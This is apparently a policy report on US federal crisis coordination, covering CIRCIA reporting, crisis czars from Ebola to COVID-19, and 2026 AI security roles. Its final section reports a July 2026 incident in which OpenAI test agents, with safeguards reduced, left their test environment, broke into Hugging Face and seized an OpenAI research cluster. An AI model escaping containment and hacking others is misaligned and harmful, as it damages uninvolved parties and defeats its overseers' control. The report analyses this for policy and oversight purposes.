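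The rule could also add to the confusion if it does not replace other reporting requirements. Ampyx Cyber's *CIRCIA Harmonization* notes that a utility may already have to report one incident to several federal agencies, each with its own deadline and definitions. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, said officials had paid a lot of attention to fitting the rule into existing requirements, according to Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026). The final text was not yet public in early October, so it is hard to judge whether they succeeded.

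If CIRCIA had applied in May 2021, Colonial would have had to report the ransom payment by May 9 and the attack by about May 10. CISA already knew about the attack from the FBI, so the main benefit would have been earlier technical details. Those would have depended on how much Colonial's investigators had learned in three days. The law would probably help more when a victim tells no agency. It would not have settled whether DOE, CISA or TSA should lead.

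## Appointed crisis coordinators, from Ebola to COVID-19

In the Colonial Pipeline shutdown, the White House chose a department to lead. For Ebola in 2014 and COVID-19 in 2020, it also appointed individuals. A crisis czar is an official the president appoints to coordinate the response to one crisis across agencies, usually without a budget or legal power to command the agencies.

A czar's influence comes mainly from access to the president. Agency heads will attend a meeting called by someone who can take a disagreement to the president, and they may let that person speak for the government. Tom Ridge, who became President Bush's homeland security adviser after September 11, thought a budget mattered too. "In Washington, it's tough to coordinate without a checkbook," he said in Government Executive's *Three Former Policy Czars Offer Advice for Ebola Point Man Ron Klain* (2014).

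### Ebola in Dallas

The Ebola epidemic that began in West Africa in 2014 killed more than 11,000 people. That May, the White House asked an office in the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) to coordinate the American response. In August, the foreign aid agency USAID took over operations in West Africa, with the CDC leading on medical questions. This worked well, according to the *Report of the Independent Panel* on the HHS Ebola response (2016), but nobody had clear guidance for running a response abroad and at home at the same time. HHS had an assistant secretary with legal authority to coordinate its domestic work, but did not make full use of that office.

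Thomas Eric Duncan flew from Liberia to Dallas on September 20. Five days later he went to a hospital with a fever, and a doctor sent him home with a diagnosis of sinusitis. He returned by ambulance on September 28, tests confirmed Ebola on September 30, and he died on October 8. Two nurses who had cared for him fell ill within a week of his death, and both recovered.

Local officials had assumed that the CDC would take over. *Trial by Ebola* (Burrough, 2015) describes a conference call the day after the diagnosis in which Clay Jenkins, the elected head of Dallas County, asked who would be in charge. "You would be in charge, Clay," answered Tom Frieden, the CDC's director. Jenkins protested that he was not a doctor, but he accepted. Frieden's answer was consistent with American law, which gives states and localities the main responsibility for public health.

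The confusion left Duncan's partner and three others in an apartment with his soiled bedding while officials worked out who would clean up. A contractor arrived on the evening of October 2 but had to wait until morning because the permits to remove the waste were not ready.

Relias Media's *A tragedy of errors* (2015) summarises the findings of a panel set up by the hospital's owner. The panel found that nobody from the CDC arrived at the hospital until three days after Duncan's second visit. Staff were unsure what role the federal advisers had and whose standards to follow, and they had to relearn how to put on and remove protective equipment as the advice changed from shift to shift.

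Frieden said that sending a full team on the first day might have prevented the first nurse's infection. This is the best evidence that the CDC's limited role harmed somebody. But the CDC's original advice on protective clothing left skin exposed, so a more forceful CDC could have given the nurses the same inadequate protection sooner.

### What Klain could and could not order

President Obama appointed Ron Klain as Ebola response coordinator on October 17, after both nurses had fallen ill. Klain, a lawyer who had been chief of staff to Vice Presidents Gore and Biden, had no medical background. According to the White House's *President Obama Names Ron Klain to Coordinate the U.S. Response to Ebola* (2014), he reported to Lisa Monaco, the homeland security adviser, and Susan Rice, the national security adviser. Monaco and Rice had been running the response, but Anthony Fauci, the government's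 leading infectious disease scientist, told Good Morning America that both had "other big jobs to do".

Ridge thought Klain should have reported directly to Obama. Bucci (2014), in *Choice of Klain for Ebola Czar*, questioned whether the government needed a czar at all, though he conceded that Klain could speak to the public while Frieden returned to managing the medical work. Klain's appointment was also temporary, under a rule that limited him to 130 days.

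He could call the agencies together, press them to settle disagreements and lobby Congress for money, but he could not spend their budgets or give orders to a state. On October 24, the governors of New York and New Jersey announced mandatory quarantine for health workers returning from treating Ebola patients, which went well beyond CDC advice. New Jersey held a nurse who had no symptoms in a hospital for nearly three days. Approaches differed even within the federal government. Defense Secretary Chuck Hagel ordered 21 days of isolation for troops returning from West Africa, while the CDC recommended only monitoring for most civilians.

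Preparations did speed up that autumn. *Early Identification and Prevention of the Spread of Ebola* (Van Beneden, Pietz and colleagues, 2016) reports that state officials designated 55 hospitals as Ebola treatment centres between October and December. Within a week of new CDC guidance on October 27, all 50 states were monitoring travellers from the affected countries. In December, Congress provided $5.4 billion of the $6.2 billion the White House had requested.

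### Did the Ebola czar work?

The independent panel credited Klain's appointment with keeping HHS and other agencies coordinated with the rest of the government. That judgment carries some weight, because the panel interviewed more than 200 people and its findings did not need HHS's approval. Its members included Thad Allen, who had replaced Michael Brown during Hurricane Katrina. But the panel was reviewing HHS's performance, and could not compare the response with one that had no czar.

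Much of the useful work had also started before Klain arrived. Obama had announced in September that he was sending troops to West Africa, and officials began screening travellers at the first of five American airports on October 11. Newmyer (2014), in *So long, Ebola Czar*, lists the new laboratories and treatment centres for which the White House praised Klain, but notes that it was hard to know how much would have happened without him.

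Doctors diagnosed only four cases of Ebola in the United States, and the last patient was a physician who had returned to New York from Guinea in October. People catch Ebola from the body fluids of someone who is already ill, so it spreads much less easily than a respiratory virus. Even the people who had lived with Duncan were not infected. Health departments monitored about 29,000 people through the end of 2015 and found no new confirmed cases, so the system that Klain helped to build never had to contain a case.

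Christopher Kirchhoff, who led the National Security Council's review of the Ebola response, wrote in Majalla that "we got lucky twice over" because the virus was not airborne and had emerged in a remote area with few links to large cities. The review warned that a future epidemic could be 10 or 100 times more difficult.

Klain seems to have improved coordination during the Ebola response, but the agencies involved already had money, expertise and a few weeks to prepare. His success therefore provides little evidence about whether a czar could control a large outbreak.

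### The leads of 2020

After Ebola, the Obama administration created a White House directorate for global health security to monitor biological threats and coordinate future responses. John Bolton closed it in 2018, in his first month as President Trump's national security adviser. CSIS's *Health Security Downgraded at the White House* warned that nobody knew which senior official would take charge of the next dangerous outbreak. Defenders of the change said it had merged the directorate's work with related offices, and some of the directorate's staff stayed.

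In 2019, HHS simulated an influenza pandemic in an exercise called Crimson Contagion. A draft report that October described confusion over whether HHS or FEMA would lead. The same question came up within five months, during the COVID-19 pandemic.

| Date in 2020 | New lead | Responsibility |
|---|---|---|
| January 29 | Alex Azar, the health secretary | White House coronavirus task force |
| February 26 | Vice President Mike Pence | The task force, with Azar still its chairman |
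| February 27 | Deborah Birx, under Pence | Coordinating the response from the White House |
| March 13 | Brett Giroir, an assistant health secretary | Testing |
| March 19 | FEMA | Federal operations, including medical supplies |
| May 15 | Operation Warp Speed | Vaccines and treatments |

Azar's first month shows that one clear leader may not be enough. The CDC and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) both answered to him, yet the CDC sent out a faulty test in early February, and the FDA did not let many other laboratories use their own until February 29. When the first Americans evacuated from Wuhan landed at a California air base in January, HHS's own agencies did not know which of them was in charge. GAO later found that poor coordination at the base had put evacuees, staff and nearby communities at risk.

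Pence's appointment brought the response closer to the president and gave governors a senior person to call. It also sidelined Azar, who kept his title, and health officials now had to coordinate public statements with Pence's office. The appointment came a day after Nancy Messonnier, a senior CDC scientist, angered Trump by warning that the virus could severely disrupt daily life. In mid-March, the CDC suspended its regular press briefings for more than two months.

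Birx was the State Department's global AIDS coordinator, and Lawfare called her a "policy czar-like figure". She had extensive experience managing epidemics but little staff. In a television interview in January 2021, she said she had been the only person in the White House working full time on the virus.

In March, FEMA took over the operational lead from HHS, although the existing pandemic plan had HHS leading with FEMA in support. FEMA was better at moving large quantities of supplies and had HHS officials in its coordination group, but it had never led the response to a national pandemic. Meanwhile, Jared Kushner, the president's son-in-law, brought in volunteers from private companies to search for protective equipment, and Peter Navarro, a trade adviser, coordinated the use of emergency powers over manufacturers. States often bid against one another and the federal government for the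 same goods.

The supply work began moving back to HHS that summer. In September 2020, GAO urged HHS and FEMA to write down who would do what after the transfer. Both departments disagreed, pointing to their earlier work on medical supplies. GAO worried that HHS might not have the staff or outside support to continue the work.

Giroir brought more order to testing, but his appointment did not make the federal government responsible for providing it. In its April plan, the White House left states to run their own testing programmes and described the federal government as the "supplier of last resort".

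The most serious conflict began in August, when Scott Atlas, a radiologist who doubted the value of masks and widespread testing, became an adviser to Trump. On August 24 the CDC said that people without symptoms did not necessarily need a test, even after close contact with an infected person, but it reversed this guidance on September 18. Birx told a House subcommittee in 2021 that she had objected to the August change and had refused to attend meetings with Atlas. Both advisers had access to the White House, but Trump preferred Atlas's advice.

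Birx also estimated that stronger measures, such as masking and limits on indoor dining, could have reduced deaths after the first wave by 30% to 40%. She had an interest in defending her own record. A clearer chain of command would have saved those lives only if the person in charge had adopted such measures.

### Operation Warp Speed

Operation Warp Speed, the programme to develop and deliver vaccines, worked much better. Moncef Slaoui, a former drug company executive, chose the vaccine candidates, while General Gustave Perna managed manufacturing and delivery. They reported to the health and defense secretaries. The programme spent billions of dollars on doses before anyone knew whether the vaccines would work, and it could use the Pentagon's contracting staff. The FDA authorised the first vaccine on December 11, less than seven months after Trump announced the programme.

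Slaoui and Perna had what Ridge thought a coordinator needed, and their task was narrower than Birx's. Scientists also deserve much of the credit, since they had spent years studying related coronaviruses and the technology behind the first vaccines.

The programme struggled where it relied on others. It aimed to vaccinate 20 million people by the end of December, but fewer than 3 million had received a dose by then. States had to organise most of the injections, and Congress did not give them substantial new money for this until late December. In September, GAO had recommended that HHS set a date for sharing a national distribution plan, but HHS had still not fully carried out the recommendation in January 2021.

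### Jeffrey Zients in 2021

President Biden took office on January 20, 2021, with Klain as his chief of staff. That day he created the post of COVID-19 response coordinator and gave it to Jeffrey Zients, a former acting budget director. Zients reported directly to Biden and had his own White House team, advantages that Klain had lacked in 2014. In March, Congress approved a large relief package that paid for vaccination and testing.

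The country was giving about 900,000 vaccine doses a day when Zients started and more than 3 million by mid-April. His team opened federal vaccination sites and sent doses directly to pharmacies. But supplies were growing anyway, partly because of contracts Warp Speed had signed, so nobody can say how much of the increase was due to better coordination.

A strong coordinator's office created a different problem in August 2021, when the White House announced that booster shots would be available to most adults from September 20. A single date made the message simple, but the FDA had not finished reviewing the evidence, and it looked as if the decision had already been made. Two of the FDA's senior vaccine officials soon announced they were leaving, and the agency's outside advisers voted against offering boosters to everyone aged 16 and over. The FDA initially authorised them for a smaller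 group.

Zients also did not prevent a shortage of home tests when the Omicron variant arrived that December. A year of central coordination from the White House had not fixed HHS either. In January 2022, GAO added the department's leadership of public health emergencies to its list of high-risk government programmes, citing more than a decade of problems that included unclear roles and inconsistent communication. Zients left that April.

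### A permanent pandemic office

In December 2022, Congress created the White House Office of Pandemic Preparedness and Response Policy so that the next president would not have to start from nothing. It opened in 2023 under Paul Friedrichs, a retired Air Force general and doctor, and took over from the White House teams for COVID-19 and mpox, according to HSToday. It also wrote an outbreak playbook and held regular interagency meetings on bird flu.

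The office had 15 employees at its peak in 2024, according to NOTUS's *The White House Is Back in the Pandemic Preparedness Game. Barely*, though Goodman reported for CNN that it once had about 20. By March 2025 it had one employee. Gerald Parker, Trump's choice to lead it, resigned that July, and the office then had no staff for about a year. In early July 2026, the administration put Sara Brenner, a former FDA official, in charge and gave her no staff. Rachel Idowu, an epidemiologist who had worked on the 2014 Ebola response, became the National Security Council's director for responding to biological threats.

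Congress could not make a president use the office it had created. A White House spokesperson told NOTUS that three White House councils were handling pandemic preparedness together. A former official told the outlet that sometimes "somebody needs to break the tie and say who's in charge".

By then another large Ebola outbreak was under way in the Democratic Republic of Congo, with about 3,200 cases and 1,405 deaths by July 25. The State Department led the American response because the administration had dissolved USAID. In June, according to the Miami Herald (2026), Secretary of State Marco Rubio told a House committee that the government was considering a full-time coordinator, but it had not named one by late July. Senate Democratic leader Schumer complained that there was no clear chain of command and no quarantine plan for returning Americans.

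The United States nevertheless sent people and money within days in the 2014, 2018 and 2026 outbreaks, according to KFF's *Comparing U.S. Ebola Outbreak Response Capabilities and Practices Over Time* (2026). It pledged $375 million in the first two months of the 2026 outbreak, compared with the $21 million it provided in the first six months of the West African outbreak. No czar was in place at the start of any of these responses, so agencies can evidently begin without one. KFF expected the lack of a coordinating structure to matter more if the 2026 outbreak lasted and the American response grew.

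### When a czar is worth having

Supporters of appointing a czar argue that only someone in the White House can settle a dispute between cabinet departments, and that the national security adviser cannot spend every day on one emergency. Opponents answer that a czar adds another layer of bureaucracy and lets agency heads avoid responsibility. The cases since 2014 suggest that both can be right, depending on what the appointee can do.

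Presidents tend to appoint coordinators late, once the existing arrangements have visibly failed. Obama appointed Klain 17 days after Duncan's diagnosis. During the 2022 mpox outbreak, Biden named a coordinator on August 2, about 11 weeks after the first American case. A late appointment can still help in an epidemic that lasts months, but it would be of little use in an emergency that did most of its damage in a day.

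Money and legal power also matter, including for Jay Clayton's AI task force in 2026. A coordinator can ask a department to use its authority sooner, but cannot create authority that no department has. Klain could not overrule a governor's quarantine, and a White House czar would have had the same difficulty with a private company that refused to share evidence.

The independent panel on Ebola suggested dividing a large response into defined parts, each with a leader who reported to one coordinator. In 2020 the administration had leaders for testing, supplies and vaccines, but Birx had no authority over them, and Pence had many other duties. The panel's design would have made the most difference where one leader's work depended on another's, as when vaccines reached the states before the states could administer them.

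## Federal roles in AI security in 2026

In July 2025 the federal government's preparations for an AI incident centred on two civilian agencies, CISA and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISI, a small unit of NIST, the Commerce Department's standards institute, tests advanced AI models. By late 2026 the director of national intelligence was coordinating AI policy, the White House had left CISA off its public list of the agencies involved, and some CAISI officials were answering to the White House.

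The White House's *America's AI Action Plan*, published in July 2025, recommended that NIST and CAISI work with AI and security companies to give incident response teams the standards, procedures and equipment to handle incidents involving AI. CISA would revise the playbooks that civilian agencies follow after an intrusion to cover AI and require security chiefs to consult CAISI. The Department of Homeland Security would run a centre where infrastructure companies could share warnings about AI threats. These were useful preparations, but the plan did not name an agency to take charge if an AI system caused an emergency.

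### The response to Mythos

In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unusually strong hacking abilities. The Treasury took the initiative. Its secretary, Scott Bessent, called in the heads of the largest banks the same day, according to *Who’s doing what on AI security in the US government?*, a guide from Horizon, an organisation that places technical experts in government. He and Vice President JD Vance had already questioned the chief executives of technology companies about the security of their models. The Treasury oversees the financial sector's security, so Bessent had reason to worry, but his department had barely been involved in AI policy before.

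Coordinating the response was arguably the National Cyber Director's job. Congress created that office in 2021 to coordinate cyber policy from the White House, after John Bolton abolished the earlier coordinator's post. *AI Cyber Risks Are Testing the Office Built to Coordinate Them* (Frazier, 2026) cites a Politico report that Bessent pushed for an executive order because he thought the director, Sean Cairncross, was moving too slowly. Cairncross has no technical background in cybersecurity, but the Senate confirmed him by a wide margin and a former director endorsed him.

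The evidence that he hesitated is thin because it comes from unnamed officials. Horizon, which also relies on press reports, credits his office with much of the drafting. He may have disagreed with Bessent about the details or the pace rather than about whether to act.

President Trump then pulled the order hours before he was due to sign it. David Sacks, his former AI adviser, had reportedly told him that companies were already letting the government test their models and that the order might slow American innovation. Neither Bessent nor Cairncross knew in advance. Frazier blames part of the confusion on the design of Cairncross's office, which has wide responsibilities but few powers of its own. Its influence therefore depends, like that of past crisis czars, on how close the director is to the president.

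Trump signed a revised order on June 2, and no known harm came of the delay. According to the lobbying firm BGR's analysis, *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), the new version cut the maximum length of the government's early access to a model from 90 days to 30 and added the commerce secretary to the officials the lead agencies had to consult. But the episode is a poor sign for a real emergency, because two senior officials had a claim to lead and an adviser outside both their offices changed the president's mind.

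Later in June, Commerce used export controls to restrict foreign access to a frontier model, one of the most advanced available. Horizon notes that Commerce had previously concentrated on chips and chipmaking equipment. The June order gave Commerce only an advisory role and did not mention export controls, but Commerce could act because it already had legal power over exports.

Companies did not necessarily follow the official division of roles either. Amazon took its concerns about safety at Anthropic to Bessent, although he did not directly oversee AI testing, according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026).

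### The June order and memorandum

Two documents assign these roles. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), mainly concerns AI and cybersecurity. *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026), from the same month, covers the use of AI by the military and intelligence agencies. The table combines their main assignments.

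| Agency | Testing AI models | Other tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Treasury | Helps design classified tests and a voluntary framework for developers | Forms a clearinghouse to find software flaws and prioritise patches |
| NSA | Helps design both, and decides which models count as "covered frontier models" | Helps companies protect advanced AI from theft and attack |
| CISA | Helps design both | Issues binding security directives to civilian agencies; helps hospitals, banks and utilities get defensive tools |
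| NIST, including CAISI | Advises on both | None |
| National Cyber Director | Advises on both; reviews test methods for national security systems | Advises on the clearinghouse |
| Director of National Intelligence | Develops test methods for national security systems, with the Pentagon | Directs intelligence work on foreign AI |
| Pentagon, apart from the NSA | Develops those methods through the NSA | Defends its own systems; updates its rules on autonomous weapons |
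| Energy | Helps plan a test range | Helps companies protect advanced AI |
| Justice | None | Gives priority to prosecuting people who use AI for hacking |
| State | None | Plans how to work with allies against foreign AI threats |
| Office of Personnel Management | None | Recruits cyber specialists; starts a reserve of outside AI experts |

Most of the new arrangements concern testing before release. A developer can ask the government whether a model is capable enough to be a "covered frontier model". If the NSA's director decides that it is, the developer can give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it. The scheme is voluntary, and the order states that it does not authorise compulsory licensing.

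The Treasury, the NSA and CISA share responsibility for setting up the tests. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, questioned how that would work, since CISA had already cut staff and the White House had proposed taking a further $700 million from the agency's budget.

Much less of either document would help once an emergency had begun. The Treasury's clearinghouse could speed up repairs if an AI system found a flaw in widely used software. CISA could order civilian agencies, but not hospitals, to install the patch. The reserve of outside experts could help agencies that lacked their own. None of these measures would determine which agency should set priorities if banks and hospitals needed the same specialists.

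The memorandum defines "AI incident response", but the public text never uses the term again or assigns responsibility for it to anyone. The definition covers preparing for, detecting and repairing malfunctions, data losses and attacks that affect an AI system. It does not clearly cover harm that a working AI system does to someone else, as in July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke into another company. A classified annex, due within 90 days of the memorandum, may fill some of these gaps.

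**Neither the Action Plan, the order nor the public text of the memorandum names a lead agency for an AI emergency.** Officials would have to rely on older directives. They could use PPD-41, which names three lead agencies, if the emergency counted as a cyber incident, or HSPD-5, which makes the Homeland Security Secretary the coordinator. The June documents leave the agencies' legal authority unchanged, so officials would have to decide which directive applied to an AI failure, possibly before anyone understood the cause.

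### CAISI's changing position

CAISI seemed the natural choice to run AI testing because it had voluntary agreements with the leading developers and had also tested foreign models. OpenAI and others in the industry wanted it to have a central role, partly because it was a civilian body rather than an intelligence agency like the NSA.

But CAISI had an unstable year. The White House removed one director, Collin Burns, after realising that he had worked for Anthropic, according to a Washington Post report cited in MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*. Chris Fall took over in April and resigned about three months later, leaving the head of NIST to run the centre as well.

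In June the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models while agencies carried out the new order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* described a fight inside the White House over who should review the most powerful models and how much the public should see. On June 26 Senator Budd wrote to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the White House science policy director, about the reports (Office of Senator Budd, *CAISI Letter*, 2026). The government finalised its voluntary testing framework in August but did not publish it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

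CAISI seems to have kept much of the model testing but lost control over its staff and what it could publish. In July, CyberScoop reported that the White House had elevated the centre's work and was using it as a main way to assess frontier models. In October, Curi (2026) reported in *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* that the Commerce Department was managing the voluntary reviews, which had covered top models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

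The administration also renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), using Trump's preferred term for AI. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed The Information's report that three senior CAISSI officials would move to the White House and answer to Kratsios and Cairncross. Six months earlier, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had reportedly invited both men to help manage the centre.

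A White House office had recently asked officials at the US centre for AI safety to report to it informally, according to an Associated Press investigation that PBS News carried on November 8 (*Staff at U.S. center for AI safety*, 2026). The investigation also found that the centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research (ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, 2026).

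Moving the experts closer to the president could help in an emergency, because their findings would quickly reach people who could act on them. But the findings might go no further, as happened with some laboratory results during the anthrax attacks. A hospital deciding whether to switch off an AI system, for example, would need to know what government testers had found.

### The Super Intelligence Force

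On October 4, 2026, Trump announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force, with Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge. It reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. The Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) lists three other leaders:

- Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission;
- Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer;
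- Scott Kupor, director of the Office of Personnel Management.

Carter (2026), in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, adds that Vance and Bessent are also members.

The task force adopted its charter on October 15, starting a 120-day period that should end in mid-February 2027. *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that the task force commissioned the president's science advisers to study cybersecurity and infrastructure, biological and other dual-use risks, and control of AI models. The task force's main job is to work out how the government should handle AI, and nobody has publicly given it command of an emergency response.

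Clayton has some advantages over Ron Klain, the Ebola czar. Clayton reports directly to the president, leads his own agency, and took the post before a large emergency rather than during one. However, his legal authority covers intelligence. He can't direct CISA or the FBI's criminal investigators, and he has no general power over private AI companies.

The public line-up of the White House AI task force included no CISA officials. Geller (2026), in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges*, noted the absence within a day of the announcement. Four weeks later, experts told Geller (2026), in *As the White House touts its AI task force*, that the group could struggle to work with infrastructure operators without CISA. CISA may be advising the group privately, but if it is not involved, hospitals and utilities could have to deal with unfamiliar officials in an emergency.

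The omission could also complicate reporting. Michael is to build a system for AI companies to warn the government about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (ways of getting round a model's safeguards), according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). The task force's leaders told companies that they would not tolerate late notification. Infrastructure companies, however, will have to report cyber incidents to CISA once its long-delayed rule takes effect. If an AI agent hacked a hospital, the developer might therefore alert the Pentagon while the hospital alerted CISA or the FBI, and somebody would have to connect the two reports quickly.

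An episode in December suggests individual agencies were still acting on their own. The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and limit further work to a small team that would coordinate with the agency. The companies had told the government about weaknesses they had found. In a joint statement on December 5, they said they had restricted access to the findings, but they announced no pause. The NSA has more expertise in cryptography than the task force, so it was a sensible agency to make the request. It is unclear whether Clayton's group took part, or who would coordinate repairs if the weaknesses affected several industries.

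### Many agencies or one

Kupor gave the clearest public defence of dividing the work. He told Curi that the task force might recommend splitting AI regulation among several federal agencies, although it was too early to know. He also argued that fixed rules could soon be out of date and have unintended consequences. He planned to start by consulting the energy, manufacturing, security and financial industries.

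There is a good case for giving each industry's regulator a role in AI security. AI may be useful or dangerous for different reasons in a bank and a power station, and regulators already understand the industries they oversee. The Energy Department's part in the Colonial Pipeline response showed how useful that knowledge can be in an emergency.

Frazier thinks fragmented authority makes it harder to respond to cyber threats. He wants Congress to give the National Cyber Director lead responsibility for responding to emerging cyber risks, and more power over agencies' cyber spending. His model is the US trade representative, a White House official to whom Congress gave primary responsibility for trade policy after the State Department had led negotiations for years. But a stronger office would not have helped much in the spring if its director disagreed with the Treasury and the president sided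 with neither.

Kupor was talking about regulation, but a single coordinator is needed most in an emergency. The government could divide regulation among many agencies and still name one to coordinate when the same AI system fails in several industries, though it has not publicly named one.

By December 4, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals for a federal AI regulator, according to "The strongest AI bills yet" in the newsletter Transformer. They were Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. Each would put the regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would also require approval before an advanced model is released, and the SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies.

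Those evaluators could give the government the inside technical knowledge it lacked during the Deepwater Horizon spill. The power to block a model would also help if the model were still causing harm. But stopping it would not restore a hospital's records or a bank's payments, so the new regulator would still need to work with CISA, the FBI and the departments responsible for each industry. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would not start for 18 months, and Trump would have to sign any of the three proposals that Congress passed.

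## The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident of July 2026

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing left their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for developers. *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident* (Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien) calls it the first publicly confirmed case of AI models breaking into an uninvolved company's systems entirely on their own. It was also the first real test of federal agencies' roles when an AI system causes the harm. No agency publicly took charge, and the two companies did most of the work that federal plans divide between the FBI and CISA.

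### From break-in to explanation

The models were working as AI agents, which carry out tasks by taking actions in software. OpenAI had reduced their safeguards to test how well they could hack, and the models searched for the answers to the test. The main dates come from Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) and OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

- **July 11–13:** The agents break into Hugging Face, which detects them and shuts them out.
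- **July 16:** Hugging Face publishes an account of the attack, which it has already reported to law enforcement. It does not know which AI model the attacker used.
- **July 19:** A security alert leads OpenAI to investigate unusual activity on its own network.
- **July 20:** OpenAI connects that activity to the attack on Hugging Face.
- **July 21:** OpenAI announces that its own models were responsible.

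Accounts differ about when OpenAI realised what had happened. Two people told Reuters that the company recognised the agent as its own on July 16, after reading Hugging Face's post, according to Fox Business' *OpenAI didn't realize its agent was responsible for hack for a week*. OpenAI said that Reuters' reporting contained inaccuracies but did not specify them. Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) reported that, by OpenAI's account, it made the connection only when it contacted Hugging Face about login details found in its investigation. According to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, OpenAI also contacted Hugging Face on July 16 as a possible victim, to ask whether the attack had affected it.

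The delay mattered because between July 13 and July 19 the agents moved further into OpenAI's network and gained full control of a research cluster. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, said afterwards that his company had suspected a leading AI developer because the agent was so sophisticated. An official with the same suspicion could have asked each large developer to check its own tests, and might have found the source several days earlier. There is no public sign that anyone in government did this.

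OpenAI also had trouble passing warnings between its own teams. In late May, one team noticed agents reaching the internet without permission, but the leaders who handled a related security incident on July 5 did not understand the wider problem. OpenAI restarted its tests a few days before the attack.

### Who told the government

Hugging Face said it had reported the incident to "law enforcement agencies" but did not name them. Reuters' sources said the company had contacted the FBI, while *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) mentions local police, and both could be right. The FBI declined to comment, so the public does not know when the bureau received the report or whether it alerted CISA, as PPD-41 requires.

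It is also unclear which agency OpenAI told first. The White House reacted two days after the company's announcement. In Reuters' *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* (2026), an unnamed White House official said that Michael Kratsios, President Trump's technology adviser, had been briefed on the disclosure and was monitoring the situation. Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Intelligence Committee, said he had spoken to OpenAI employees.

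The White House did not publicly name a lead agency. Its choice of Kratsios suggests that it saw the event mainly as a matter of AI policy, since his science policy office does not run emergencies. Neither the FBI nor CISA seems to have publicly described its part in the response. The government also does not appear to have formed a Cyber UCG. It probably had no duty to, because the federal severity scale measures harm and the known harm was modest, even though OpenAI called the event "an unprecedented cyber incident".

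Hugging Face managed its own recovery with help from outside forensic specialists. Its staff tried to use advanced commercial AI models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attacker, but the models' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish a defender studying an attack from somebody carrying one out. The company switched to a model it could run on its own computers. Federal plans do not cover what to do when AI safeguards block defenders in this way.

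OpenAI later gave Hugging Face special access to its models for defensive work. No agency had the job of arranging such access during an attack, and a small hospital might not have the skills or equipment for Hugging Face's solution. Covino and colleagues want a federal strategy to give government agencies and infrastructure operators access to the most capable models for defence.

### From a crime to a company's accident

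At first, the FBI had a report of a crime and an unknown attacker to find and stop. OpenAI then identified itself, stopped the tests and deactivated the unreleased model that had driven most of the attack. The FBI's remaining question was whether anybody had committed a crime.

The main federal hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, forbids accessing a computer without authorisation. According to Above the Law, a legal news site, the act is infamously broad, and excitement about rogue AI had distracted people from the law enforcement side of the story. But the act's main offences require a person to act knowingly or intentionally, and no OpenAI employee is known to have wanted the agents to attack Hugging Face. *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026) treats it as an open question whether a company could be liable when the "actor" is an autonomous agent.

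Delangue said he strongly believed there had been no malicious intent at OpenAI, while Alex Bores, a New York state legislator who sponsored the state's AI safety law, called the incident a crime. It is unclear whether the FBI kept a case open.

The NTSB can hand an air crash investigation to the FBI if the crash appears to be a crime. In July 2026 the evidence first suggested a crime and then an accident, and no federal agency was responsible for investigating accidents caused by AI. The Cyber Safety Review Board might have investigated the incident if the administration had not dismissed its members.

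OpenAI therefore investigated itself, with help from the security company CrowdStrike. It asked two independent research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to study how the agents had behaved. The two groups published a 91-page analysis on August 26, but Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had limited them to events between July 7 and July 13. That excluded the warnings in May and the agents' last six days inside OpenAI's network. OpenAI covered both periods in its own account, and it had the logs and engineers that an outside investigator would have needed. But the company responsible for the accident decided what the outside researchers could examine, a decision the NTSB makes for itself when it investigates a crash.

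### No duty to report

No law clearly required OpenAI to tell anyone. Covino and colleagues found no federal requirement to report incidents involving models that a company uses only internally. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act cover critical safety incidents, but Booth explains that these must risk more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The New York law does not take effect until January 2027. Bores, who sponsored it, said that the version the legislature passed would have required disclosure, and that the governor signed a weaker one after companies lobbied against the bill.

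The June order's voluntary testing scheme probably would not have helped either, because the model mainly responsible was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. Covino and colleagues suggest extending the scheme to cover models from the moment a company starts using them internally.

*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) argues for stronger rules on sharing information. LawAI, the legal think tank where Arnold works, also wants the government to have powers to investigate serious incidents and well-defined ways of responding to them. Reporting rules would have had a limited effect in July, because OpenAI could not have reported an attack it had not noticed. They would have helped more with the earlier warning signs if they had covered agents' attempts to leave a test environment.

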